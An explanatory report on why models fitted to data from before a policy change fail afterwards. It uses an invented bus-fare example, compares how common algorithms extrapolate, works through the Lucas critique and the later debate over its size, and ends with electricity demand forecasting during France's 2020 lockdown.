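# Predicting outcomes after a policy change: why models fitted to earlier data fail, and how structural constraints help them extrapolate

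## What changes in the data when a policy changes?

Policy forecasting means predicting the effects of a change to a rule, price or programme before it happens. Economists, epidemiologists and transport planners usually collect records from before the change, fit a model that links inputs (a tax rate, a fare, a household's characteristics) to an outcome (revenue, journeys, income), and then feed the new policy into the model. A *policy break* is the moment the rule changes, and a *policy regime* is a period or setting with one rule in force.

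Questions about a policy's effects vary widely in difficulty. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman 2008) distinguishes three: what a past policy did where it was adopted, what the same policy would do in another place or at another time, and what a policy that has never been tried would do. Heckman notes that analysts face the third question daily, with only past history as evidence.

The following sections use an invented example of a city's bus system. The city has charged three different fares over the years and counted the daily trips under each. It will now charge $3.00.

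| Fare | Daily trips (thousands) |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 |
| $1.50 | 92 |
| $2.00 | 86 |
| $3.00 | ? |

How many trips a day should the city expect at the new fare?

### Support, interpolation and extrapolation

Statisticians describe a regime by a probability distribution, which gives how often each combination of input x and outcome y turns up. Write P(x, y) for the distribution before the break and P′(x, y) for the one after it. Each splits into two factors:

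P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Here P(x) is how often each input value occurs, and P(y | x) is how often each outcome occurs at a given input value. For the buses, P(x) is the share of days at each fare, and P(y | x) is how often each trip count occurs on days with a given fare. A policy break can change either factor or both.

The *support* is the set of input values that occur in the training data. Formally, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). The support of the bus data is three fares. King and Zeng point out in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that an analyst with many observations at exactly the value of interest can average their outcomes without assuming anything about the shape of the relationship. This works for those three fares but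 not for $3.00, where there are no observations.

*Extrapolation* is prediction at input values outside the support, though definitions differ slightly. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, call everything inside the support interpolation and everything outside it extrapolation. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, take data at 0, 1 and 3 and count any other value between 0 and 3 as interpolation, and only values below 0 or above 3 as extrapolation. This report uses the first, stricter definition, under which a fare of $1.75 would be extrapolation, although it would be interpolation under the second. A fare of $3.00 is classified the same way under both.

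A prediction outside the support is harder to notice when the model has several inputs. The city's data may include days with $2.00 fares and days with snow, but no snowy days with $2.00 fares. King and Zeng point out that with ten variables, each divided into ten bands, it takes ten billion observations to put one in every combination of bands. Most real datasets therefore leave nearly all of their input space empty, and a new policy can fall in the empty part even when the data include each of its features separately.

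### Covariate shift and mechanism change

In *covariate shift*, input values become more or less common, but the expected outcome at each value stays the same. In *mechanism change*, the expected outcome at a given input value changes. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) illustrates the difference with user activity on an online service. If average activity changes because more young people have signed up, and each age group behaves as it did before, only the mix of users has changed. If activity changes while the users' demographics stay the same, the link between demographics and activity has changed.

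That test works because both periods contain users of the same ages. When the new inputs fall outside the old support, the distinction becomes unclear. Chen and Xia show that the old P(y | x) has no definite value at points that never occurred, so the average gap between the old and new relationships over the new inputs could take any value, and no sample can estimate it. For example, we can't tell whether riders' response to a $3.00 fare changed, because there is no old response to that fare for comparison. Saying that "the relationship holds" there is an assumption about an unseen part of the curve.

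Chen and Xia avoid this problem by pairing each new input mostly with nearby old ones and measuring how far outcomes differ within the pairs. This gives a well-defined number, but comparing $3.00 days with $2.00 days combines any real change in riders' behaviour with the ordinary drop in trips at a higher fare.

Whether a change counts as one of mechanism also depends on which inputs the data include. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients, who are the least likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, the recovery rate among treated patients changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before. A forecaster without data on severity cannot tell this apart from a change in the treatment. Such gaps are common in the tabular data that policy work relies on. According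 to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes are prevalent in tables because of missing variables and hidden common causes, while changes in the inputs dominate in image data, where people label pictures consistently.

### Three things that can happen after a policy break

**The inputs can move outside the range of the earlier data while the relationship stays the same.** Suppose a country raises its motorway speed limit from 100 to 130 km/h, and its engineers have measured braking distances only up to 100. The physics of braking is the same at both speeds. On a dry road the distance in metres is roughly 0.005 times the square of the speed, which gives 32 metres at 80 km/h, 50 at 100 and 84.5 at 130. An engineer who knows this formula can use it at the new limit, but one who extends a straight line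 through the measurements at 80 and 100 will predict 77 metres, which is 7.5 too few.

**The relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.** Barboza and colleagues describe a patient who becomes resistant to a drug. The data cover the dose thoroughly, but its effect is now weaker. They also describe a product for which demand depended only on price until a new tax began to affect demand too. For a model whose only input is the shelf price, the same price then corresponds to fewer sales. If the input were the price including tax, the old relationship might still hold, which is one reason to choose inputs as carefully as the model.

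**People adapt to the rule.** In the 1990s Colombia began using a long questionnaire to score households from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people. After municipal officials learned the scoring formula, some time after July 1997, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at 47. Among batches of families with almost identical answers in the same month, 97% of the families fell below the cut-off. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, show no such break. Once officials knew the formula, a score just under 47 could reflect an official's help as well as poverty.

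The Colombian example shows that this happens, but not how much it harms prediction. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the harm in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app predicted traits such as income from the way people used their phones, and paid participants if it classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the decision rule worked, the performance of standard machine-learning models fell by 23% on average. Performance fell by only about 8% for a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to fake (it is harder to get other people to call than to send texts). They distinguish this from covariate shift, in which inputs change for outside reasons. Here, using the prediction changes the link between inputs and outcome.

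How much people adapt to a policy change depends partly on whether they notice it, and bus passengers will notice a fare of $3.00. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that if a central bank departs systematically from its usual policy, forward-looking households and firms revise their beliefs about future policy and behave differently, so responses estimated from the past no longer apply. According to earlier work cited in the paper, the public may not notice a small enough departure for a long time.

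For the city, all of this can happen at once. Riders' willingness to pay may be unchanged, but nobody has observed how many would ride at $3.00. A metro line may open in the same month, so that even the old $2.00 fare would no longer produce 86 thousand trips. Or commuters may respond to the steep rise by buying bicycles and cars, and some would not return if the fare later went back to $2.00.

### Why held-out testing misses all three

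The usual check on a predictive model is to set aside a random part of the records, fit the model to the rest, and measure its error on the part set aside. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part each time. The procedure estimates the average error ℓ(y, h(x)) of a model h under the old distribution P, but the city needs the average under the new distribution P′.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) makes this objection to both cross-validation and the bootstrap, which assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. If the city sets aside one day in five at random for testing, each of those days has a fare of $1.00, $1.50 or $2.00. A model could predict the outcomes on all of them perfectly and still be badly wrong about a fare of $3.00. Likewise, the engineers' held-out stops were all at 100 km/h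 or less, the clinic's held-out patients had not yet become resistant, and Colombia's early records predate the officials' knowledge of the formula.

Old data can help estimate how a model will perform when the mix of cases changes. Subbaswamy and colleagues search the test set for the subgroup on which a model does worst, to measure how much its accuracy would fall if such cases became more common. But the method only changes how often recorded events occur. They note that an emergency department's records can't be used to determine how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department.

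The gap can be large even when nobody changes a policy. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a smartphone in a disused mine from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. A random split overstated precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 compared with tests on phones absent from the training data, and by 0.41 compared with tests on people absent from it. This was partly because overlapping stretches of the same walk ended up in both the training and test sets. Daily trip counts from the same month would leak information similarly. The random split also poorly predicted which version of the input data would do best in the harder tests.

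### What has to come from outside the data

Economists call the number of trips the city would see at $3.00, while it still charges $2.00, a *counterfactual*, meaning the outcome under a policy other than the one in force. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) use the word more narrowly, for hindsight about a particular case (would this patient have had heart failure after a year of exercise?), and call questions about the effect of an action *interventional*. A purely statistical model is unreliable for both kinds of question. In their example, the number of storks predicts birth rates in Europe fairly well, but bringing in more storks would not raise them.

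A *reduced-form model*, such as a curve through the three bus fares, describes the observed association between inputs and outcome without separating people's behaviour from the policy in force. A *structural model* describes how the outcome comes about, such as how each rider weighs the bus against driving or walking, with parameters that are assumed not to change with the policy. Both terms have changed in meaning over the years. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, recalls that "structural" originally meant invariant to a particular class of policy interventions, and therefore suitable for forecasting the effects of policies in that class. The restriction to a class matters because riders' tastes may well stay the same after a fare rise but change when driverless taxis arrive.

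If the parameters really do stay the same when the policy changes, a structural model has a considerable advantage. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), named after a family of macroeconomic models (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium), sets this out formally. The modeller keeps the parameters, puts in the new policy rule and solves the model again, whereas a reduced-form fit has the old rule built into its estimates and is biased under any other. The economist Robert Lucas made the classic version of this argument in 1976. In practice, structural models have a mixed record. Heckman lists decades of estimates that varied widely with the assumed functional form, some of them absurd. He recommends a more modest approach, which goes back to Jacob Marschak in 1953, of estimating only the combinations of parameters that the policy question requires.

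A *structural constraint* is a weaker assumption still. It uses outside knowledge to restrict the shape of a relationship or how far it can change, for example by requiring that trips never rise when the fare does. Even if an analyst imposes no constraint on purpose, the learning method has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the data equally well. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that ensembles of decision trees continue at a constant level beyond the range of the data, while some other methods continue in a straight line. Neither extrapolation is based on evidence from outside that range.

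Sometimes data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range without fixing its value, which is called *partial identification*. Suppose a pollster contacts 100 people, 90 reply, and 54 of those favor a measure. Between 54% and 64% of the 100 then favor it, depending on the views of the ten who did not reply, and more careful arithmetic cannot narrow that range. Pfister and Bühlmann treat extrapolation similarly, using a lower and an upper curve that coincide on the support of the data and can separate beyond it. A stronger assumption brings the curves closer together but is more likely to be false.

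## Why does a model that fits the past fail after the change?

A model can fit earlier data closely and still fail after a policy change for three reasons. The new policy may lie outside what the earlier data cover, so the forecast depends on how the algorithm happens to extrapolate. People's expectations about the old policy may have shaped the fitted coefficients. Or past policymakers may have been reacting to the outcome, which produces an association that disappears once they stop.

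### Three fits to the bus data

The least-squares line through the three bus fares, with trips in thousands, is

trips = 113.7 − 14 × fare

It misses each of the three counts by less than 0.7 thousand, and at $3.00 it gives about 72 thousand trips. A quadratic passes through all three points exactly:

trips = 122 − 26 × fare + 4 × fare²

At $3.00 this gives 80 thousand. A decision tree divides the fares into bands and predicts the average outcome of the training data in each band. If each observed fare has its own band and the top band starts at $1.75, then $3.00 and $10.00 both fall into the same band as $2.00, and the tree predicts 86 thousand for all three.

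These differences matter for the city's budget. Revenue is $172,000 a day at the $2.00 fare. At $3.00, the line predicts $215,000, the quadratic $240,000 and the tree $258,000, so the tree's predicted gain is twice the line's.

The tree and the quadratic both fit the three observations perfectly, so goodness of fit does not help to choose between them. The quadratic reaches its lowest point at $3.25 and then rises, so at $5.50 it predicts 100 thousand trips, as many as at $1.00. No transport planner would believe this, but the three observations do not contradict it.

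### What common algorithms do beyond their data

Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* why tree predictions flatten. Each final band, or leaf, stores an average of training outcomes, so no prediction can leave the range of those outcomes. Trees that instead fit a straight line in each leaf can predict beyond that range, but their predictions may rise or fall steeply and with unjustified confidence, especially if a leaf contains few observations.

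Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, have the same limit. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on tables generated from mathematical word problems, such as computing a price after a discount and tax. In the main test, each method learned from 102 rows and then predicted the answers in the 26 rows where they were largest. In most of these 26 rows, every main input was within its earlier range and only the answer was higher than before. Four kinds of tree ensemble got 0.0% to 0.2% of answers right to the nearest whole number. Their typical errors were larger than if they had guessed the average test answer every time.

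The strongest of the other standard methods, a pretrained neural network for tables called TabPFN v2.5, followed the trend fairly well but gave the exact answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 39.5% when the test rows were a random sample. Sixteen times as much data raised its accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on random rows, but by only 0.4 points on the largest answers. A program that searches for short formulas got 76.1% of the largest answers right from the same rows. The tables therefore contained enough information, and the difference came from the methods' inductive bias. However, the comparison favours formula search because every table came from an exact rule without noise, which is rarely true of policy data.

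**Neural networks.** Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero below some threshold and rise in a straight line above it. The network's function is therefore a chain of straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever. If a ReLU network fit the three bus observations exactly and changed slope only at $1.50, its prediction would fall by 12 thousand trips for each extra dollar beyond that point, to 74 thousand at $3.00.

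*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analyses idealised two-layer networks, which are infinitely wide and learn in infinitesimal steps. It proves that the network's slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and that the difference between the slope and this constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

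If the true relationship is linear, this is an advantage. The proof requires training data that extend in every direction from the origin, and the errors were much larger when one input had the same value throughout training. Such constant inputs are common in policy work. If a tax rate has never changed, a model can't learn even a linear response to it from the records.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on the curve y = x² for inputs between −3 and 3. All three fitted it almost exactly in that range. Outside it, they behaved differently:

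- The ReLU network continued roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 that line gives 27, where the true value is 36.
- A network of sigmoid units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, grew in a straight line on both sides. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

The GELU network was the closest of the three between −6 and 6, but its error grows without limit further out. A ranking of methods just outside the data may therefore not hold for a larger policy change. Rocha and colleagues point out that ReLU networks extrapolate |x| almost perfectly, because the function consists of two straight pieces and the training range includes the bend. A network can't learn a bend that lies outside its training range. For example, if ridership collapses above $2.50 because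 cycling becomes cheaper than the fare, data up to $2.00 won't show it.

The predictions of larger networks may instead drift towards a constant. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), this constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing any input. To reconcile the two findings, Rocha and colleagues say that networks with many inputs, bounded outputs or layers that rescale their signals tend to converge, while simple regression networks without these features diverge. They consider convergence more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible prediction than an absurd one.

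**Kernel methods.** These methods predict from the outcomes at similar inputs, and a *kernel* is the function that measures similarity. A Gaussian process, the best-known probabilistic version, starts from a prior mean m(x), which is the analyst's guess before seeing data, and corrects it using the observations. *Posterior Consistency for Gaussian Process Approximations of Bayesian Posterior Distributions* (2016) gives the prediction for data without noise as

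m(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − m(X))

Here X and y are the training inputs and outcomes, k(x, X) lists the similarity of the new input x to each training input, and K contains the similarities among the training inputs. The most common kernel is exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Far from the data, k(x, X) is close to zero and the correction vanishes, leaving only the prior mean. *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors* (2020) estimates that this kernel reaches about one length-scale beyond the observations, and notes that analysts commonly set the prior mean to zero.

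With a length-scale of 50 cents and a prior mean of zero, the forecast at the $3.00 bus fare is 11 thousand trips. If the prior mean is instead the average of the three counts, the forecast is 92 thousand, more than the city carries at $2.00. Both versions pass exactly through all three observations.

| Method | How it continues beyond $2.00 | Trips at $3.00 (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, prior mean zero | Falls towards zero | 11 |
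| Straight line | Same slope throughout | 72 |
| ReLU network with one bend at $1.50 | Slope of the last piece | 74 |
| Quadratic | Same curvature throughout | 80 |
| Decision tree | Constant | 86 |
| Gaussian process, prior mean at the data average | Returns to the average | 92 |

### How coefficients come to contain the old policy

More observations at $3.00 would show which curve to use, but they do not help when the relationship itself depends on the policy. The standard example comes from the large economic models of the 1960s and early 1970s, which implied that a country could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that this trade-off resulted partly from the policies in force when economists collected the data.

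A simplified version of Lucas's example has two equations. Let y be output relative to its trend, in percent, and π the inflation rate. Firms produce more than usual only if inflation is higher than they expected:

y_t = β(π_t − expected π_t)

The central bank's policy makes inflation persist from one year to the next, with some random variation u:

π_t = ψπ_{t−1} + u_t

If firms understand the policy, they expect inflation of ψπ_{t−1}. Substituting this into the first equation gives

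y_t = βπ_t − βψπ_{t−1}

An economist can estimate this equation without data on expectations by regressing output on current and past inflation. With enough data, the estimates will be accurate. But the coefficient on past inflation is −βψ, which depends on both firms (β) and the central bank (ψ).

Suppose that β is 0.5 and ψ is 0.8. The fitted equation is then

y_t = 0.5π_t − 0.4π_{t−1}

Now the central bank adopts a stricter policy that lowers ψ to 0.2, and firms understand it. Inflation falls from 10% last year to 2% this year. The old equation predicts output of 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −3, a severe recession. But firms expected inflation of 0.2 × 10 = 2%, which is what they got, so output stays on trend, at 0. The old equation gives −3 because it implicitly assumes that firms still expect inflation of 8%.

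The same equation also predicts a false long-run trade-off between inflation and output. If inflation stays at 10%, the equation predicts that output will be 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 1% above trend every year. But firms would come to expect 10% inflation, and the extra output would disappear. In Lucas's fuller version, even β depends on policy, because firms see the price of their own product but not the general price level. If policy makes general inflation more erratic, firms attribute more of any rise in their own price to general inflation and raise output less.

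Lucas wrote the general argument as a pair of equations. Policy follows a rule with parameters λ, and the rest of the economy follows

Y_{t+1} = F(Y_t, X_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

where Y is the state of the economy, X the policy variable and ε random shocks. The usual practice was to estimate θ once and then try out different policies X. But θ is itself a function of the policy rule. To predict the effect of a new rule, an economist has to know how θ varies with λ, which requires either data from several regimes, real or simulated, or a theory of how people decide.

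Lucas also calculated how large the error might be for a tax credit on business investment. Economists' standard estimates were based on the assumption that firms regarded any change in the credit as permanent. But a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy equipment now, before the discount ends, whereas a permanent one makes equipment a little cheaper to own every year. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas found that the effect of a frequent but always short-lived credit would be about 7 times the standard estimate. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then present for one, it would be about 4.5 times. These figures are calculated from a model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected that more realistic delays would reduce the 4.5 figure somewhat.

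Economists at the time could object that their models forecast well. Lucas agreed, but attributed this to constant adjustment. Forecasters ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often and shifted the intercepts whenever recent errors ran in one direction. Such adjustments keep next quarter's forecast close to the actual outcome even if the coefficients are drifting. Accurate short-term forecasts are therefore no evidence that a simulation will be accurate when it holds the coefficients fixed under a different policy for ten years.

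Ragnar Frisch set out the idea in 1938, and Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944. Haavelmo compared such relationships to the one between a car's throttle and its speed on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure it very accurately, but it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. In 1976, Lucas credited Jacob Marschak's 1953 essay on measurement for policy, among other works. He applied the argument to the models that governments were using and showed how their coefficients for consumption, investment and inflation would change with policy.

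### When past policy reacted to the outcome

A model can also fail when nobody's expectations change and the new policy is within the old range. Suppose the bus city runs 200 buses on ordinary days, when there are 86,000 trips, and 220 on days with a football match or a festival, when there are 96,000. Suppose also that the extra buses only relieve crowding and attract no new riders. A regression of trips on buses still gives 500 extra trips for each extra bus.

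If the city decides to run 220 buses every day, the regression predicts 96 thousand trips on an ordinary day, but the city gets 86 thousand. If it instead assigns the extra buses by lottery, days with 200 and 220 buses will average the same number of trips, and the association will disappear. The regression's prediction is wrong because of *confounding*, meaning that the events affected both the number of buses and the number of trips. Held-out testing would not reveal the problem, because the association holds as long as the city follows its old schedule.

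Adding a column for events, so that the model compares days of the same kind, does not solve the problem if the city always followed its schedule, because the data then contain no ordinary day with 220 buses. The column replaces confounding with a lack of support, meaning there are no data for the case being predicted, and the forecast again depends on how the algorithm fills the gap. Only exceptions to the schedule, such as a match cancelled after the city had sent out the extra buses, would show the effect of buses alone.

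Central banks deliberately adjust interest rates in response to the economy, which makes the effect of those rates hard to infer from past data. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, quotes an estimate that between 1987 and 1997 the US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by about 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation, and by about 0.8 for each point by which output exceeded its potential. High rates therefore tend to coincide with booms, even if they reduce output. An analyst who simply compared quarters with high rates to quarters with low rates could conclude that raising rates stimulates the economy.

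According to *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, early work on choosing policy by regression required past policy to be as good as randomised. Economists now often use structural vector autoregressions, which predict several economic series from their joint past and try to isolate the part of policy that was a surprise. This addresses confounding because the surprises are defined as changes in policy that were not reactions to the state of the economy. But the estimated response to surprises may not apply to a new policy that everyone knows about, which is the problem Lucas raised.

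### The dispute over the size of Lucas's effect

In the inflation example, the old equation's forecast error is β × (new ψ − old ψ) × π_{t−1}. With the numbers above, this is 0.5 × (−0.6) × 10 = −3. If ψ had fallen only from 0.8 to 0.7, the error would have been −0.5. Lucas's argument proves that the coefficient changes if people understand the new policy, but not that the change is large. Economists have disagreed for decades about how large it is.

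#### Why fitted equations looked stable

Rudebusch asked why researchers who tested equations fitted to past data often found them stable. Several studies had found that the Federal Reserve's behaviour changed substantially around 1980, so by Lucas's argument the equations should have shifted as well.

To test whether this counts against the Lucas critique, Rudebusch simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction. People looked ahead, knew the central bank's rule and recognised a new rule at once. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under one rule and then 120 under another, with rules based on estimates of actual US policy. Rudebusch fitted a standard model without expectations to the simulated data, tested whether its coefficients had changed at the midpoint, and repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

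The test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. In the economies with forward-looking people, its median detection rate was 6% of simulations, and its highest was 15.8%. The coefficients had changed, but so little that the test could rarely distinguish the change from noise. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the sensitivity of output to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to about 45%.

The simulations show that an equation can look stable even if Lucas's argument is right. They also suggest that past US policy changes may have done little damage to forecasts from such equations, but this result depends on the economy assumed in the simulations. Jesper Lindé found significant shifts in a similar exercise in 2001, using a different model and rules for the money supply. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model describes the movements of actual economies poorly.

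Rudebusch's design also limits the result in two ways. Two of the estimated early rules made the simulated economy unstable, so Rudebusch strengthened their response to inflation and adjusted the later rules similarly to preserve the contrast. The simulations also left out changes in constant terms, such as those from a lower inflation target. Rudebusch warned that an equation that held through past policy changes may not suit a policy outside historical experience.

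#### Shifts in means

The econometrician David Hendry explained failed forecasts differently. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000), he divided forecast errors into their possible sources and concluded that most systematic failures come from shifts in the average level of a series. Changes in how variables respond to each other are much harder to detect.

A small example shows why. Suppose economic growth averages 3%, and half of any deviation from the average carries over to the next quarter:

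growth_t − 3 = 0.5 × (growth_{t−1} − 3) + random shock

If growth is now 3%, the model forecasts 3% for every future quarter. Suppose the average falls to 1%. Expected growth is then 2% next quarter, 1.5% the quarter after, and closer to 1% each quarter after that, so every forecast is too high. Now suppose the average stays at 3% but the coefficient changes from 0.5 to −0.5, reversing the response. The forecasts will be wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out because growth is above 3% about as often as below it.

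Hendry simulated a two-variable system in which three of the four response coefficients changed sign halfway through 120 observations. Tests with a 5% false-alarm rate detected the break in fewer than 25% of the samples, even when they used the correct break date. But most of the variables' responses to a shock had reversed, so a policymaker relying on the fitted model could have pushed the economy in the wrong direction.

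A failed forecast is weak evidence for Lucas's mechanism, because forecasts usually fail when an average shifts, and a war or a change in oil prices can cause such a shift, as can a policy. But accurate forecasts are equally weak evidence that a model will correctly predict a policy's effect. Hendry added that a model that forecasts badly after averages shift can still be useful for policy analysis if its response coefficients are right.

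The two explanations also overlap more than Hendry's conclusion suggests. Suppose the central bank in the earlier example aims for a higher average inflation rate, so that its rule becomes π_t = c + ψπ_{t−1} + u_t. Firms expect the extra c, so the output equation gains a constant of −βc. When the bank changes c, the average forecast error changes too. An observer would record a shift in the mean, but its cause is the adjustment of expectations that Lucas described. Rudebusch's simulations left out this case. A shift in the mean therefore does not rule out Lucas's mechanism unless the cause of the shift is known.

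#### Tests on actual policy changes

A more direct test is to find a break in a policy rule and check whether people's behaviour changed at the same time. *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?* (Farmer, 2002) summarises the best-known case. In 1992, Carlo Favero and David Hendry found that the process governing the British money supply had changed, but a single equation for the public's demand for money fitted the whole period. Expected inflation was one of the equation's inputs, so they argued that the equation should have shifted if people had adjusted their expectations rationally. A 1995 survey by Neil Ericsson and John Irons reported similar results in many other studies.

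Hendry and Farmer offer three possible explanations for this. Hendry argues that when sudden breaks can occur, people sensibly use simple forecasting rules that do not depend on the policy. If firms in the inflation example always expect last year's inflation to continue, output is β(π_t − π_{t−1}) under any ψ, and the coefficients never change. Farmer suggests that people may need time to learn a new policy, and that while they learn, their expectations are neither the old ones nor the correct ones. The explanation Farmer prefers is that the economy may have many possible equilibria, each sustained by different beliefs, in which case rational expectations no longer tie the coefficients to the policy rule.

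Farmer also notes that several economists consider these tests weak in small samples. Rudebusch's and Hendry's simulations support this concern, since their tests missed most of the changes. A test that finds no break can put an upper limit on the size of the effect only if it would have detected a larger one. Stability tests do sometimes reject models, and Rudebusch points out that these include several that economists built to withstand Lucas's critique, with parameters for tastes and technology that policy was not supposed to affect.

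#### Small changes that people do not notice

Some economists accept Lucas's argument but limit it to large policy changes. From 1982 on, Christopher Sims argued that permanent switches from one rule to another are unrealistic. People have a range of possible policies in mind, and what looks like a new rule may be one they already considered likely, in which case they have little reason to change their behaviour. If the public is slow to notice a small departure from the usual policy, an equation fitted to past data could still give a good forecast.

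Lucas anticipated part of this reply. People learn about an unannounced policy only gradually, and their behaviour in the meantime is hard to predict. But some adjustments are immediate. In Lucas's example of a temporary income tax surcharge, households respond by spending a larger share of their remaining income because they know the tax will end.

The current literature treats forecasts based on surprises as reasonable for modest policy changes over short periods. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* applies the method to US monetary policy, choosing an interest rate path for the eight quarters from the start of 2006. The chosen path was substantially tighter than the actual one. The Federal Reserve would have had to surprise the public by large amounts for several consecutive quarters to follow it, and the paper concedes that this makes the assumption that the public would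 keep being surprised less credible.

The alternative is to announce the path in advance and predict its effect from how the economy responded to earlier news about future policy. For a large class of linear models, these forecasts avoid Lucas's critique if researchers can measure the responses to several distinct kinds of policy news. The 2006 application had three kinds. When the calculation used point estimates alone, the recommended policy differed in both shape and direction from the one based on surprises.

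## How large were forecast errors when lockdowns began?

In France, the average error of a standard model of electricity demand rose from 1.4% of demand to 4.8% in the first month of lockdown in 2020. The effect of a policy change on forecast errors is easier to measure here than in macroeconomics, because lockdowns began on known dates and grid companies forecast demand for every hour or half-hour of the next day. Macroeconomists often can't date a policy change exactly, and their quarterly data give them few forecasts to check afterwards.

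### Why the usual inputs missed the lockdown

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied a generalized additive model (GAM), the type that the country's main electricity provider, EDF, relies on most. A GAM adds up a separate smooth curve for each input:

demand = constant + f₁(time of year) + f₂(temperature) + … + random error

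Obst and colleagues fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019. The inputs were the calendar (day of the week, time of year, summer or winter time, and a long-term trend), current and recent temperatures, and demand one day and one week earlier.

The French lockdown took effect at midday on Tuesday 17 March 2020. The model's calendar inputs were the same as for any other Tuesday in mid-March, and the lockdown did not affect its temperature input. Its past demand input reflected the lockdown only from the following day. Demand normally rises steeply from Sunday to Monday, so the model scaled up Sunday's demand to predict Monday's. Under lockdown, demand every day resembled a Saturday's and the Monday rise largely disappeared, so the model's Monday forecasts were too high.

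This was mechanism change, since the same weekday and temperature now went with lower demand. But the models were also missing an input, just as the severity of the patients' conditions was missing in the earlier medical example. A model with data on how many people were at work might have needed much less correction.

### How much updating recovered in France

The table gives average errors as a percentage of actual demand. The second period starts on 16 March because people had already changed their behaviour by then. Obst and colleagues used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in real use would have been somewhat larger.

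| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, not updated | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Past demand only (ARIMA) | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| GAM with Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| GAM with Kalman filter and break date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| GAM, fine-tuned | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| GAM with changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| GAM with Italian changes, then fine-tuned | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
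| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

A Kalman filter keeps the shape of each curve but multiplies it by a factor, which it corrects after every new observation. Suppose there is a single factor, starting at 1, and the model predicts 60 gigawatts (GW) when actual demand is 54 GW. The size of the correction depends on the factor's assumed uncertainty relative to the ordinary noise in demand. If the factor is uncertain by 1% and the noise is 3 GW, the filter attributes most of the error to noise, lowers the factor to 0.996 and predicts 59.8 GW for the same conditions the next day. If the factor is uncertain by 10%, the filter lowers it to 0.92 and predicts 55.2 GW.

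Obst and colleagues sharply raised their model's uncertainty on the day the lockdown began, which reduced the first month's error from 3.66% to 2.73%. They needed to know the date the lockdown began, but not whether demand would rise or fall.

In fine-tuning, the forecaster starts from the old coefficients and moves them in 50 to 100 small steps towards values that fit the new observations better. Stopping early keeps the coefficients close to those fitted to years of earlier data, which matters when there are only a few days of new data.

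In the first month, the error of the GAM without updates was 3.4 percentage points above its pre-lockdown level. Fine-tuning and the Kalman filter with a break date each removed about 60% of this excess. From mid-April, the excess was smaller, and the filter removed almost 90% of it.

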